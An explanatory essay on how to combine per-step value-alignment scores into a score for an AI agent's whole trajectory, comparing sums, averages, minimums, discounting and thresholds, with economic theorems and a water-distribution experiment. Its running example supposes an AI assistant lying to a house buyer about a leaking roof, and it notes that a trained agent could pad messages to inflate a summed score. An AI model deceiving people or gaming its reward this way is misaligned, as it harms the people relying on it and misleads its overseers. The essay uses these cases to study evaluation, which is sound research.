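# How to score the value alignment of a whole sequence of actions

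## Trajectories, step scores and rules for combining them

Value alignment is the degree to which the behaviour of an agent, usually an AI system, fits human values such as honesty, fairness or safety. Researchers can score it one action at a time, giving a number to each answer, payment or deleted file. But most agents take many actions to finish a job, and the people who build, buy or regulate them also want to know how well the whole run went. To get a single score for the run, researchers need a rule for combining the step scores. They can take the sum, the average or the lowest score, or give late steps more weight than early ones. Some philosophers doubt that any such formula can work, because they think the values of the parts do not determine the value of the whole. The problem is older than AI. Philosophers face it when they ask how good a life is, given its good and bad periods,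 and economists face it when they weigh the welfare of successive generations.

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions an agent passes through, where a state is the situation at one moment. A *step score* is a number for how well one action, or the state it leads to, fits a given value. An *aggregation rule* is a function that combines a trajectory's step scores into one score for the whole trajectory. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents built from language models, defines two more terms. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, ending in success, failure or a time-out, so a trajectory is the record of an episode. The *horizon* of a task is the number of successive decisions it takes to complete.

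### Why the whole run needs a score

According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), the trajectories of language-model agents now run from ten to more than a hundred turns. A turn is one response from the model and one reply from its environment, such as a web page or a file system. In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns. Someone who looks only at the result of such a run, such as a repaired program or a booked trip, learns little about what the agent did along the way. Chen and colleagues observe that the field's common unit of analysis is shifting from the final outcome to the trajectory.

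Looking only at single steps fails in a different way, because steps that are safe separately can cause harm together. In an example from *SafetyDrift* (2026), reading an internal document is safe, and so is sending an email, but an agent that reads a document containing credentials and then sends an email has caused a data leak. In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) treat safety as a property of the trajectory and criticize step-by-step evaluation for missing how risk accumulates.

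The email case also shows a limit of aggregation. If a scorer judges each action in isolation and gives both full marks, no aggregation rule can distinguish the leak from a harmless pair of actions, because the rule receives the same two numbers either way. When scoring the email, the scorer needs a record of what the agent has already read.

### The formal setting

A precise statement of the problem comes from research on *value-aware* agents, programs that carry an explicit representation of some human values and reason with it. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, describe the world as a labelled transition system (S, A, T). S contains every state the world can be in and A every action open to the agents, while each transition in T links a state, an action and the state that follows. A path is a chain of transitions in which each begins where the last one ended:

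s₀ –a₁→ s₁ –a₂→ … –aₙ→ sₙ

A path is the same thing as a trajectory. The step score comes from Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*. For each value v, they use a function f_v that assigns every state a number from −1 (the state strongly opposes v) to +1 (it strongly promotes v). Their example is a simulated society of 200 agents who pay taxes into a common fund and share out the proceeds. For equality, one of the values in the example, they set f(s) = 1 − 2·GI(s), where GI is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for perfect inequality. A Gini index of 0.25 gives a score of 0.5. The designer chooses the formula, and Montes and Sierra acknowledge that a value has no score until someone decides what it means in the case at hand.

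Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation*, drop the bounds on f and define the alignment of a path P with a value v as

agg_v(P) = agg(f_v(s₀), f_v(s₁), …, f_v(sₙ)),

where agg is an aggregation function. (They write the scores inside set braces. A list is the better reading, because a set has no order and keeps only one copy of a repeated number.)

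The definition does not specify the function agg, and researchers have chosen it in several ways. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues take the average because their agent may run forever and the average makes path length irrelevant, though they add that a path with the best average may still be unacceptable. Montes and Sierra score only the last state, and note that counting all the visited states would also require a way to combine them, perhaps the average or the minimum. Sierra and colleagues average over transitions and call the equal weights an initial proposal. They suggest that one might prefer a steady rise to fluctuation, or give more weight to the distant future. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, mention a discount that gives the distant future less weight. Both papers leave the choice between these weightings to future work.

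In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) define alignment with a value without using step scores, as a ranking of whole trajectories that allows ties. They then represent the ranking by assigning each trajectory a number. As a simplification, they next consider only numbers that a sum of step rewards can produce. The sum is therefore an assumption about the ranking, not part of their definition of alignment. Barez and Torr (2023), who use an average in *Measuring Value Alignment*, also warn that preferences might not be additive.

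Before combining step scores, we also have to choose whether each one measures how good the new state is or how much better it is than the previous state. Barez and Torr measure the change. In their example of a self-driving car, the norm "always drive slowly" keeps the car in the state Safe, so the norm's alignment with safety is 0 because nothing changes. A car that stayed in an unsafe state throughout would also get 0. If the change is simply f(s′) − f(s), the sum along a path is f(sₙ) − f(s₀), which depends only on the first and last states. From here on, a step score measures how good the step or the resulting state is, rather than the improvement.

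### Four trajectories compared

A client selling a house asks an AI assistant to deal with a buyer. The value is honesty, and each message the assistant sends gets a score from 0 for a plain lie to 1 for complete candour. The correspondence might go in four ways.

- **A:** five messages, all true, each leaving out something the buyer would have liked to know. Every message scores 0.65.
- **B:** four candid messages at 0.9. In the fifth the assistant writes that the roof has never leaked, although its files show that it has. That message scores 0.
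- **C:** the scores of B in reverse. The lie about the roof comes first and four candid messages follow.
- **D:** eight messages, all evasive, at 0.5 each.

The table applies four rules. The last weights each step in proportion to its position, so the weights in a run of five messages are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. Under this rule, C scores 0.9 × 14/15 = 0.84 and B scores 0.9 × 10/15 = 0.60.

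| Rule | A | B | C | D | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 3.25 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 4.00 | D; B and C tied; A |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.50 | B and C tied; A; D |
| Minimum | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | A; D; B and C tied |
| Rising weights | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.50 | C; A; B; D |

Each of the four runs ranks first, alone or tied, under one rule and last under another. Two people could therefore agree on how honest every message is and still disagree about which assistant to choose if they use different rules.

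Some of these rankings also depend on the scale. D wins under the sum because it has three extra messages and each adds half a point. On a scale from −1 to +1, like the one Montes and Sierra use for states, a score x becomes 2x − 1 and an evasive message counts 0. The sums are then 2.2 for B and C, 1.5 for A and 0 for D, which puts D last. The average and the minimum keep their rankings under that change. A nonlinear change can alter the average's ranking too. Taking the square root of every score keeps the messages in the same order but moves A ahead of B and C, with an average of 0.81 against 0.76. The minimum still keeps its ranking, because it depends only on the order of the messages. Anyone who averages honesty scores therefore has to justify the distances between the scores as well as their order.

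Rules differ mainly in four properties.

- *Separability* is the condition that how some steps compare does not depend on what the other steps are. The sum meets it. The minimum does not: a more candid first message makes no difference to B, which ends in a lie, but it could raise the score of a run without one.
- *Compensation* is the making up of a low step score by high scores elsewhere. Under the average, four candid messages lift B above A in spite of the lie, and under the minimum no number of candid messages could.
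- *Order* matters under some rules only. The sum, the average and the minimum are symmetric, meaning that they give the same result however the steps are arranged, so they cannot separate B from C; the rising weights are order-sensitive and can.
- *Length* affects the sum, as D shows, while the average stays the same if a run goes on at the same level. Montes and Sierra advise keeping all paths equally long, and in that case the sum and the average rank them identically.

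### Three uses of a trajectory score

People want trajectory scores to compare agents, to decide whether particular conduct was acceptable, and to train agents. A rule for combining step scores that works well for one of these purposes may work badly for another.

Comparing agents also requires combining results across trajectories, because each agent produces many. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, give agents harmful requests and report the share of trajectories in which the agent carried out at least one action that violates safety criteria. This measure is an average over trajectories, but a single bad step is enough for a trajectory to count as a violation. If a plain lie is the only violation, B and C count against the assistant and A and D do not, so an assistant that produced only evasive runs like D would have a perfect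 record. To measure what the run accomplished, they also report the share of trajectories in which the agent achieved the harmful goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses an average throughout and counts one way of acting as better than another if its average reward is higher.

Deciding whether a run is acceptable requires a cut-off, since a run can be better than another and still not good enough. The verdict depends as much on the rule for combining step scores as on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.7 on the average score, B passes despite its lie, and A fails. A judge can also reach a verdict without step scores. *The Shadow Self* (2026) uses a language model as the judge and gives it the whole trajectory, including tool calls, reasoning steps and the final response. The judge answers yes or no to whether the agent took a specified risky action, and whether it considered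 taking one.

Sun and colleagues object to judging a run only after it ends, when it is too late to prevent harm. In each of their 1,139 trajectories, they mark the turn where the first sign of danger appears and the turn where continuing would make the harm irreversible. A monitor gets full credit only if it stops the agent after the danger appears and before the harm is irreversible, and correctly names the danger. Such a monitor has to score unfinished trajectories, and the rules for combining step scores differ in how early they can fix the final score. Trajectory C opens with a lie, so it scores 0 after one message under both the minimum and the average. Its minimum will stay at 0, but its average can still rise to 0.72.

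The terms used for training come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical feedback on its actions. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after a step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, often with discounting, which multiplies the weight of each successive reward by a constant factor γ below one. With γ = 0.9, B has a return of 3.10 and C has one of 2.79, so discounting gives the higher return to the run that starts well. The agent's *policy* is a function that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy to raise the expected return.

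A step score can serve directly as a reward. In the 2024 paper by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, a simulated tanker truck delivers water to four villages, and the reward for each action is the equity of the resulting water distribution. Training pushes an agent toward whatever the rule for combining scores ranks highest, so the rule's faults show up in the agent's behaviour. For example, if each message gets an honesty score between 0 and 1, an assistant trained to maximise the sum can raise its total by sending more messages.

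Many language-model agents receive a single reward for success or failure at the end of a run. Zhang points out that one wrong tool call then gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. *TRACE* (2026) adds that this reward can rank a successful trajectory above a failed one but cannot separate useful steps from harmful ones within a trajectory. If B gets a failing mark, training discourages its four candid messages along with the lie.

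Step rewards avoid this, provided that the score of a whole trajectory can be split into scores for its steps. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) assume that it can in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, they treat a car journey's alignment with sustainability as the sum of the scores of its road segments. This assumption lets them calculate over single transitions instead of whole trajectories.

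## The view that a trajectory is as good as the sum or average of its steps

Additive rules are easy to compute, and they can also be defended on principle by appeal to separability, the idea that the better way of taking some steps doesn't depend on the other steps. Suppose an assistant is about to write its fourth message to a house buyer and can either disclose a boundary dispute or dodge the question. Disclosure is more honest, and it seems to remain so whether the first message was candid or a lie, since the buyer needs the truth about the boundary either way. If separability holds for every group of steps, then under fairly mild further conditions some additive rule reproduces the ranking of whole trajectories exactly. Anyone who rejects all additive rules therefore has to reject one of those conditions or find a case where separability fails.

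Additive rules also register every improvement, so each candid message counts in full even after a plain lie. An agent halfway through a run can choose its next steps without reconsidering its earlier ones, because those add the same constant to every option. Abel and Ho (2026) note in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that rewards of this kind suit dynamic programming, a family of methods that solve a long decision problem one step at a time.

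### The separability theorem

The economist Gérard Debreu published the central result in 1960, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* states it for bundles of goods, and *A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026) contains a compact modern version. The result requires four conditions when applied to trajectories with a fixed number of steps.

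- The ranking covers every pair of trajectories, is transitive, and is continuous, so that tiny changes in the steps never overturn a clear preference.
- Each step can take a continuous range of levels, and any level of one step can occur with any levels of the others.
- At least three steps make a difference to the ranking.
- Every group of steps is separable from the rest.

Then there are functions v₁, …, vₙ, one for each step, such that one trajectory ranks at least as high as another exactly when its total v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ) is at least as great.

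A conversation of three messages shows why. We write the baseline conversation as (0, 0, 0), where the numbers count units of improvement in each message, not honesty scores. We pick any small improvement in the first message and call it one unit. We then set one unit for the second and third messages to be an improvement the judge considers equally good, so that (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) all tie.

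(0, 1, 0) ties with (0, 0, 1), and the first message is the same in both. By separability, they still tie if we raise that message to level 1 in both, so (1, 1, 0) ties with (1, 0, 1). By the same reasoning, (1, 0, 1) ties with (0, 1, 1), so all three conversations with two single improvements are equally good. We then define level 2 of each message so that (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) tie with these three.

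The definition could still turn out to be inconsistent. If units really add up, (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) must tie, because each contains three. They do:

- (2, 1, 0) ties with (2, 0, 1), because a unit in the second message is worth a unit in the third.
- (2, 0, 1) ties with (1, 1, 1), because (2, 0, 0) ties with (1, 1, 0) and we may raise the third message in both.
- (1, 2, 0) ties with (1, 1, 1) by the same two moves with the first and second messages exchanged.

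Repeating the construction gives levels 3, 4 and so on, and smaller units give the levels in between. The number of units in a message is its value on the additive scale.

The scale on which the steps' values add up may differ from the one the judge started with. Suppose a judge scores a trajectory of three messages by multiplying their honesty scores, all above zero. Each message has a baseline of 0.2, and a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 counts as one unit. Raising one message by two units must be as good as raising two messages by one unit each, so two units above the baseline is 0.8, since 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2. Each unit therefore doubles a message's score, and ranking trajectories by the product is the same as ranking them by the sum of the scores' logarithms.

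With only two steps, separability is not enough to guarantee an additive score, because there is no third step to measure against. Bergstrom ranks pairs (x, y) by x + y + xy². The pairs (1, 1) and (3, 0) tie at 3, and (3, 2) and (8, 1) tie at 17. On any additive scale, these ties would imply that (1, 2) ties with (8, 0), but those pairs score 7 and 8.

The economist W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that it isn't necessary to check every group. If two overlapping groups are separable, so are their union, their overlap and what remains of each. A run of five messages has 30 groups to check, excluding the empty group and the whole run, but checking the four pairs of neighbouring messages is enough. Gorman's theorem requires that improving a group always improves the whole. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples where the theorem fails under a weaker condition, which allows an improvement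 to a group to make no difference to the whole. The minimum meets only the weaker condition, so Gorman's theorem can't be used to rewrite it as a sum.

The theorem does not justify averaging just any scores an evaluator has. It yields a separate function for each step, and even if the ranking is symmetric and one function v works for every step, v(0.9) need not be 0.9. But Bergstrom shows that the additive scale is unique apart from a common unit and a constant for each step, so evaluators can test their scores. They can ask a judge whether a conversation stays equally honest when one message's score drops from 0.9 to 0.65 and another's rises from 0.4 to 0.65. If the judge says no, the scores are on the wrong scale for averaging.

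### Discounting and the separability of times

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied plans of consumption that run forever, and derived from a few simple postulates that the planner must, for broad classes of plans, prefer good things sooner. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, reduce the intuitive part of the argument to two conditions. One is that trade-offs between the first two periods do not depend on later periods. The other is *stationarity*: if two plans begin with the same period, dropping it and moving everything else forward by one period leaves their ranking unchanged. With some technical conditions, these give the discounted sum

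u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …, with 0 < ρ < 1.

The constant factor comes from stationarity. Dropping a shared first period moves every later period one place earlier. For the ranking to stay the same, each period's function must be the same multiple ρ of the one before. With an infinite horizon, ρ must also be below one, or the distant future would never stop mattering. The argument doesn't require discounting in a conversation of five messages. Many economists also think discounting is unfair to later generations.

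Bleichrodt and colleagues also repaired the original proof, which did not specify the plans it covered and unintentionally implied that utility is bounded. They call stationarity the most critical empirical condition in the model. People violate it, and economists have responded with hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls with delay.

In *Weighing Lives* (2004), the philosopher John Broome asks how a person's wellbeing at different times determines the wellbeing of their whole life. He had earlier argued, according to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, that one distribution of wellbeing within a fixed group of people is better than another if and only if its weighted total is greater. The chapter *Separability of Lives* bases separability across people on the principle of personal good, roughly that a distribution is better if it is better for someone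 and worse for nobody. Separability across times is harder to defend, because a moment has no good of its own in the way a person has. Broome also points to the value of longevity. One eighty-year life and two successive forty-year lives can look the same at every moment, yet the long life may be better.

Whether an agent's steps can be treated as separable therefore depends a lot on who they affect. If an assistant in a benefits office decides the claims of a hundred strangers, the separability of people supports treating its steps as separable too. It doesn't support treating five messages to one house buyer that way, because they all affect the same person.

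### When a goal can be a sum of rewards

In reinforcement learning, the additive view is called the *reward hypothesis*. Richard Sutton, who formulated it, proposed that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out which preferences fit that description. It begins with preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries that yield histories with given probabilities. Its first four axioms are those of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory.

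1. *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, one is better or they tie.
2. *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better.
4. *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C ties with B.

Preferences that satisfy these four have a utility u for whole histories, but not yet a score for each step. The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, deals with what happens when the same transition t (one observation and the action taken) comes before two histories A and B. Bowling and colleagues state it as an indifference between lotteries. In terms of utility, it requires that

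u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)],

where t·A is A with t placed in front and γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. A shared opening may shrink the difference between two continuations but cannot reverse it. If B is the empty history, with utility 0, the equation becomes u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A). Calling u(t) the reward r(t) and unrolling gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) and so on. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms, and they formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

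This family includes more than the plain sum, because the discount can depend on what the agent does. Suppose a lie about the roof makes the buyer distrust everything that follows, so the discount γ is 0.2 after a lie and 1 after a candid message. Trajectory B, which ends with the lie, still totals 3.6, but trajectory C, which opens with it, totals 0.2 × 3.6 = 0.72.

Unlike Debreu's theorem, this one does not need three steps or a continuous range of levels, because lotteries supply the unit of measurement. But it does assume independence, which excludes some familiar goals. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one expected total while keeping another above a floor can violate both independence and continuity. A firm has such a goal if it wants its assistant to make as many sales as possible while keeping its expected level of honesty acceptable.

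To compare policies as well as histories, they assume that one policy is better than another if, from some point on, the histories it produces always rank higher. Abel and Ho find this natural but call it "just one choice". The theorem also doesn't establish that honesty or fairness satisfies the axioms, so a designer would need to check this before writing a reward for either.

### Additive scores for norms, values and harms

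Research on value-aware agents puts the average to work in choosing norms. Montes and Sierra restate the formula of Sierra, Osman and colleagues for the alignment of a norm n with a value v:

alignment(n, v) = (sum of Prf_v(s, s′) over all transitions in all paths) / (total number of transitions).

The paths are those possible once the norm is in force, and Prf_v(s, s′) is a number from −1 to +1 for how strongly the new state is preferred to the old one under v. Barez and Torr take the average within each path first and then average over paths. This two-stage average equals the pooled average over all transitions when all paths have the same length, but the two can otherwise differ widely. If a norm allows one path with a single transition at +1 and another with nine transitions at 0, the pooled formula gives 0.1 and the two-stage formula gives 0.5.

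Barez and Torr compare two norms by subtracting one's alignment score from the other's. In their driving example, "drive fast when safe" can take the car from Safe to Unsafe, a change of −0.2, and then to Accident, a further change of −0.4. The norm's average over the possible paths is about −0.22, so it ranks below "always drive slowly", which scores 0.

Montes and Sierra apply the formula to strategies in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, they get 6 each. If only one does, that player gets nothing and the other gets 9. For the value of equality, the score of each round is 1 − 2|x − y|/(x + y), where x and y are the players' accumulated wealth. Suppose the players cooperate in nine of ten rounds, and in the other round one exploits the other. The average score is 0.98 if the exploitation comes in the last round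 but 0.49 if it comes in the first, because the gap in wealth lowers every later score. The order of the actions therefore matters a great deal even though the average weights every round equally, since the state depends on past actions.

Research on learning values from people also adds up scores over steps, but it scores several values at once. In their 2026 study of the value systems of societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give each state and action a vector R(s, a) with one reward per value. A person's value system is a list of positive weights W that add up to one, and a trajectory's score is the sum of W·R(s, a) over its steps. In a footnote, they allow discounting where short-term alignment has priority. Because the score is a weighted sum, a gain in one value can make up for a loss in another, so a trajectory that includes a lie can score higher than an honest one if the lie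 saves enough time.

People compare pairs of trajectories, indicating which one fits each value better and which one they prefer overall. From these comparisons, the learning algorithm fits the rewards, sorts people into groups with similar preferences and finds weights for each group. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measure how often the learned ranking for a value agrees with people's comparisons. Poor agreement might mean that people disagree about what the value requires. It might also mean that their ranking is not additive, in which case more data would not help. A companion paper by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues uses the same weighted form for simulated firefighters and for route choice on a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

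Counting harmful acts is also an additive rule, in which each act scores −1. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used such counts for agents playing 134 text-based adventure games. It totaled deception, physical harm and other violations over a whole game and expressed the result as a percentage of the total for a player choosing actions at random. More recent tests involve agents that use real software tools, and some, such as the one by Zhang, Shen and colleagues, instead report the share of runs with at least one violation. That share is the same for an agent that lies once per run and one that lies twenty times. A count distinguishes these agents, but it also tends to rise with the length of the run.

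### The problem of length

Debreu's theorem applies to comparisons between trajectories with the same number of steps. When lengths vary, the sum and the average can rank trajectories differently, and each has problems.

If all scores are positive, a long enough run of mediocre steps has a higher sum than any short run of excellent ones. Five messages scored 0.9 each total 4.5, while 46 messages scored 0.1 each total 4.6. The same problem arises in population ethics, where it is known as Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. If we add up wellbeing, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members all flourish. Temkin (2009), in *Aggregation within lives*, argues that objections to adding across lives sometimes also apply within a single life.

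The usual repair is to subtract a constant c from every score before adding. Broome's counterpart for lives is the *neutral level*, the wellbeing at which an extra period makes a life neither better nor worse. The constant doesn't affect how runs of equal length rank against each other, which is why Debreu's theorem doesn't determine its value, but it can decide the ranking of runs of different lengths. With c = 0.5, evasive messages add nothing, as on the scale from −1 to +1, but many messages scored just above 0.5 can still outrank a few much better ones. For example, 201 messages at 0.51 total 2.01, while five at 0.9 total 2.0. If c is high, good messages can lower the total. With c = 0.9, a message at 0.85 does so, and an assistant that never replies therefore scores higher than one that answers a question almost perfectly.

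Averaging the step scores removes the reward for padding, but it ignores how much the agent did, so one message at 0.9 beats a hundred at 0.89. Adding a decent step can lower the score. Four messages at 0.9 followed by a routine acknowledgement at 0.8 average 0.88, so the assistant would have scored higher without the acknowledgement. A poor step can also raise the score, as when a further evasion at 0.3 follows steps that average 0.2.

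These cases are awkward for anyone who favours the average because of separability. Adding a message that scores 0.7 improves trajectory A, whose average is 0.65, but worsens trajectory B, whose average is 0.72. Whether the extra step is an improvement therefore depends on the other steps, which separability was supposed to rule out. The average also fails the fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues when histories differ in length. Adding the same opening step to two one-step continuations halves the difference between their averages, but adding it to two two-step continuations leaves two-thirds of the difference, so no single γ(t) fits both.

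A defender of separability should therefore prefer a sum with a stated neutral level when trajectories vary in length. The average makes sense when the task fixes the number of steps, or when the goal is to measure an assistant's typical honesty rather than its total.

### When one step changes the value of another

Suppose an assistant has two opportunities to warn the buyer about the roof, and one warning is enough, whenever it comes. Let a be the value that a warning adds at the first opportunity and b the value it adds at the second. Both a and b must be positive, because either warning is valuable on its own. But two warnings are no better than one, so a + b must equal a, which makes b 0. This contradicts b being positive, so no additive rule over the two actions fits.

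Bergstrom gives a similar example with goods. A commuter prefers a car to a bicycle if either comes with ten gallons of petrol, but prefers the bicycle if there is no petrol. The value of many steps in an agent's work likewise depends on its other steps. Making a backup matters much more if the agent later deletes the original files.

In the framework of Bowling and colleagues, a discount of zero after the first warning would make the second worthless, along with everything else the assistant says afterwards. If a repeated warning is actually harmful, say because it frightens the buyer into withdrawing, no discount works. Warning the buyer is then better than silence if the assistant has been silent so far but worse if it has already given a warning, and the fifth axiom rules out such a reversal.

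Defenders of the additive view can reply that "giving a warning" misdescribes the step, because telling a buyer about the roof is a different act when the buyer already knows. If the state records whether the buyer knows, the warning can score 1 when it is news to the buyer and 0 when it isn't, or less than 0 if repeating it does harm. The sum then gives the right answer in every case. Bowling and colleagues report that adding to the state in this way resolves a counterexample of the same form, in which the acceptable policies are those that take different actions in two states. The accumulated wealth in Montes and Sierra's game serves a similar purpose.

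The reply is convincing for the warning, because the buyer's ignorance is a fact about the situation when the assistant acts, and a good scorer would take it into account anyway. But the reply weakens the argument for the sum, because Debreu's theorem requires that any version of one step can occur with any version of the others. Bergstrom points out that this assumption rules out cases where what is possible in one group depends on what happens in another. Redescribing the steps produces such cases, because the assistant cannot inform an ignorant buyer at the second opportunity if it gave the warning at the first. A trajectory's value could still be the sum of its steps' values, but the theorem no longer supports that view.

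If the description of an act may include the entire history, any rule can be rewritten as a sum, and calling a rule additive no longer excludes anything. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, mention standards for acceptable paths that an earlier reward-based method could not express, which suggests that the limits on a description matter in practice. A sensible limit is to admit only facts that bear on the value of the act when the agent performs it. This limit admits what the buyer knows. In trajectory B, it rules out using the lie in the fifth message to mark down the third, because the buyer's situation at the third message does not depend on a lie the assistant has not yet told.

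## The view that a trajectory is only as good as its worst step

Under an additive rule, the four candid messages in trajectory B can make up for its lie about the roof. The buyer now owns a house that leaks and is unlikely to find this reasonable. Anyone who thinks that no amount of candour about the boiler makes up for that lie needs a rule that limits how much good steps can offset bad ones.

The simplest such rule scores a trajectory by its lowest-scoring step. Economists call this rule maximin when they compare futures by their worst-off generation. A threshold rule rejects any trajectory with a step that scores below a set level, then ranks the rest by another rule, often the average. A threshold of 0.4 rules out B and C because each contains a lie, and A ranks above D because its average is 0.65 and D's is 0.50. With a threshold of 0.6, only A remains.

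### Admissible paths

Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues brought this idea into research on value-aware agents in *On Admissible Behaviours for Goal-Oriented Decision-Making of Value-Aware Agents* (2023). They kept the aggregate score but argued that an agent should refuse some sequences of actions even when that score is good. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) give the example of a drought, where a plan that at some point leaves people without enough water for basic needs is unacceptable even if it distributes water equitably on average.

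They use the term *value-admissible behaviour* for a criterion that separates the acceptable paths from the rest, and they define three.

- *Local behaviour*: each action leads to the highest-scoring state the agent could have reached from where it was.
- *ε-local behaviour*: each action leads to a state that scores within ε of that best one, where ε is a small tolerance.
- *τ-constrained behaviour*: every state the path reaches scores at least τ. This is a threshold rule.

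The two local standards judge each step against the agent's available options, while the threshold sets a fixed minimum score. Suppose the buyer asks about a lawsuit that the client wants kept confidential, and the most honest reply available scores 0.4. That reply satisfies the local standards, but a threshold of 0.5 forbids it. If every path leads to that question, no path is admissible under the threshold. The local standards always permit at least one action, but they compare options only one step ahead, so a series of best available steps can still end badly.

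### Training an agent to respect a limit

Reinforcement learning handles limits of this kind with *constrained Markov decision processes*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit d on the expected total cost. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return within this limit.

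To express a threshold, a designer sets the cost to 1 for every step that scores below τ and 0 for every other step, and sets the limit d to 0. Costs are never negative, so an expected total of 0 means the policy has no chance of taking a step that scores below τ. With d = 0.05, up to one run in twenty could contain a violation. Rewards and costs are totaled separately, so a high reward can't make up for exceeding the limit.

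Many learning algorithms, however, enforce the limit with a penalty. They subtract λ times the amount of violation from the reward, and raise λ for as long as the agent keeps breaking the limit. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do this in their 2024 paper, and they cap λ at the average reward divided by the average share of steps in violation. They say this guarantees that a path without violations always beats a path with some. But suppose the average reward is 0.8 and a tenth of steps are violations, so that λ is 8. A path that averages 0.90 with 1% of its steps in violation then scores 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82, which beats a path that averages 0.80 without violations. A finite penalty still lets higher reward make up for some violations, especially early in training, when violations are common and λ is low.

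### The water experiment

The 2024 paper tests these ideas on its simulated tanker truck, which carries up to 60,000 litres from a reservoir to the four villages, with 25, 260, 1,000 and 1,050 inhabitants. At each step the truck drives to a neighbouring point and delivers water in multiples of 15,000 litres, or refills. The villagers use more water when they have more. The equity score after each step is one minus the Gini index of the water available to each person. The threshold τ is 0.7 and the tolerance ε is 0.1.

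Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared three methods. The first always takes the fairest available step. The second learns, over 30,000 simulated episodes, to maximise average equity while staying within ε of the fairest step. The third learns the same way but also incurs the penalty for falling below the threshold. In the main test, the villages began with 0, 300, 200 and 200 litres per person, and the truck delivered three million litres.

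| Method | Average equity | Falls below 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fairest step each time | 0.71 | many |
| Learning over the path | 0.842 | one |
| Learning with the threshold | 0.812 | none |

Taking the fairest step each time produced the lowest average and the most violations, and the truck never served the village of 25. This happened because of how the Gini index measures equity. Suppose everyone else has 200 litres. If the small village has nothing, equity is 0.989, because its inhabitants are only 1.1% of the population. The smallest delivery would give each of them 600 litres and lower equity to 0.979, so delivering nothing looks fairer at that moment. The villagers would use most of the surplus within a few hours, but a method that looks only one step ahead can't account for this.

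The threshold lowered average equity by about 0.03 in this test. Its benefit was less clear when the researchers repeated the test from 1,000 random starting points. Both learning methods then averaged about 0.82 and broke the threshold in about 5.6% of steps. A fourth method, trained without either restriction and given the tolerance only during the test, averaged 0.86 and broke the threshold in 3.65% of steps. The threshold helped when the researchers tightened ε to 0.01 without retraining. The method trained with the threshold averaged 0.84 and broke it in 3.56% of steps, while the other two learning methods averaged below 0.81 and broke it in at least 18%. Some violations were probably unavoidable, since a random starting point can itself be very unequal.

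A simulation with one map, one value and one threshold can show that choosing the best step each time may fail badly, and that a limit can be imposed with little loss. It can't show how large the loss would be elsewhere, or that 0.7 is the right limit. A limit of 0.7 would not protect the small village, because equity can stay at 0.989 while 25 people have no water. The minimum picks out the worst moment, but the score at each moment already averages over people. To protect every village, a designer would have to score each state by the village with the least water per person.

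### Whether later good acts can make up for a wrong

Philosophers call compensation between acts *moral offsetting*. Foerster's *Moral Offsetting* (2019) describes Jeff, who eats meat but gives an extra $200 a year to animal charities. He has worked out that the donation prevents as much harm as his diet causes. The donation might offset the *wrongness* of eating meat, so that doing both is permissible although eating meat alone would be wrong. Or it might offset only the *blameworthiness*, so that Jeff still does something wrong but is no worse a person than if he had done neither.

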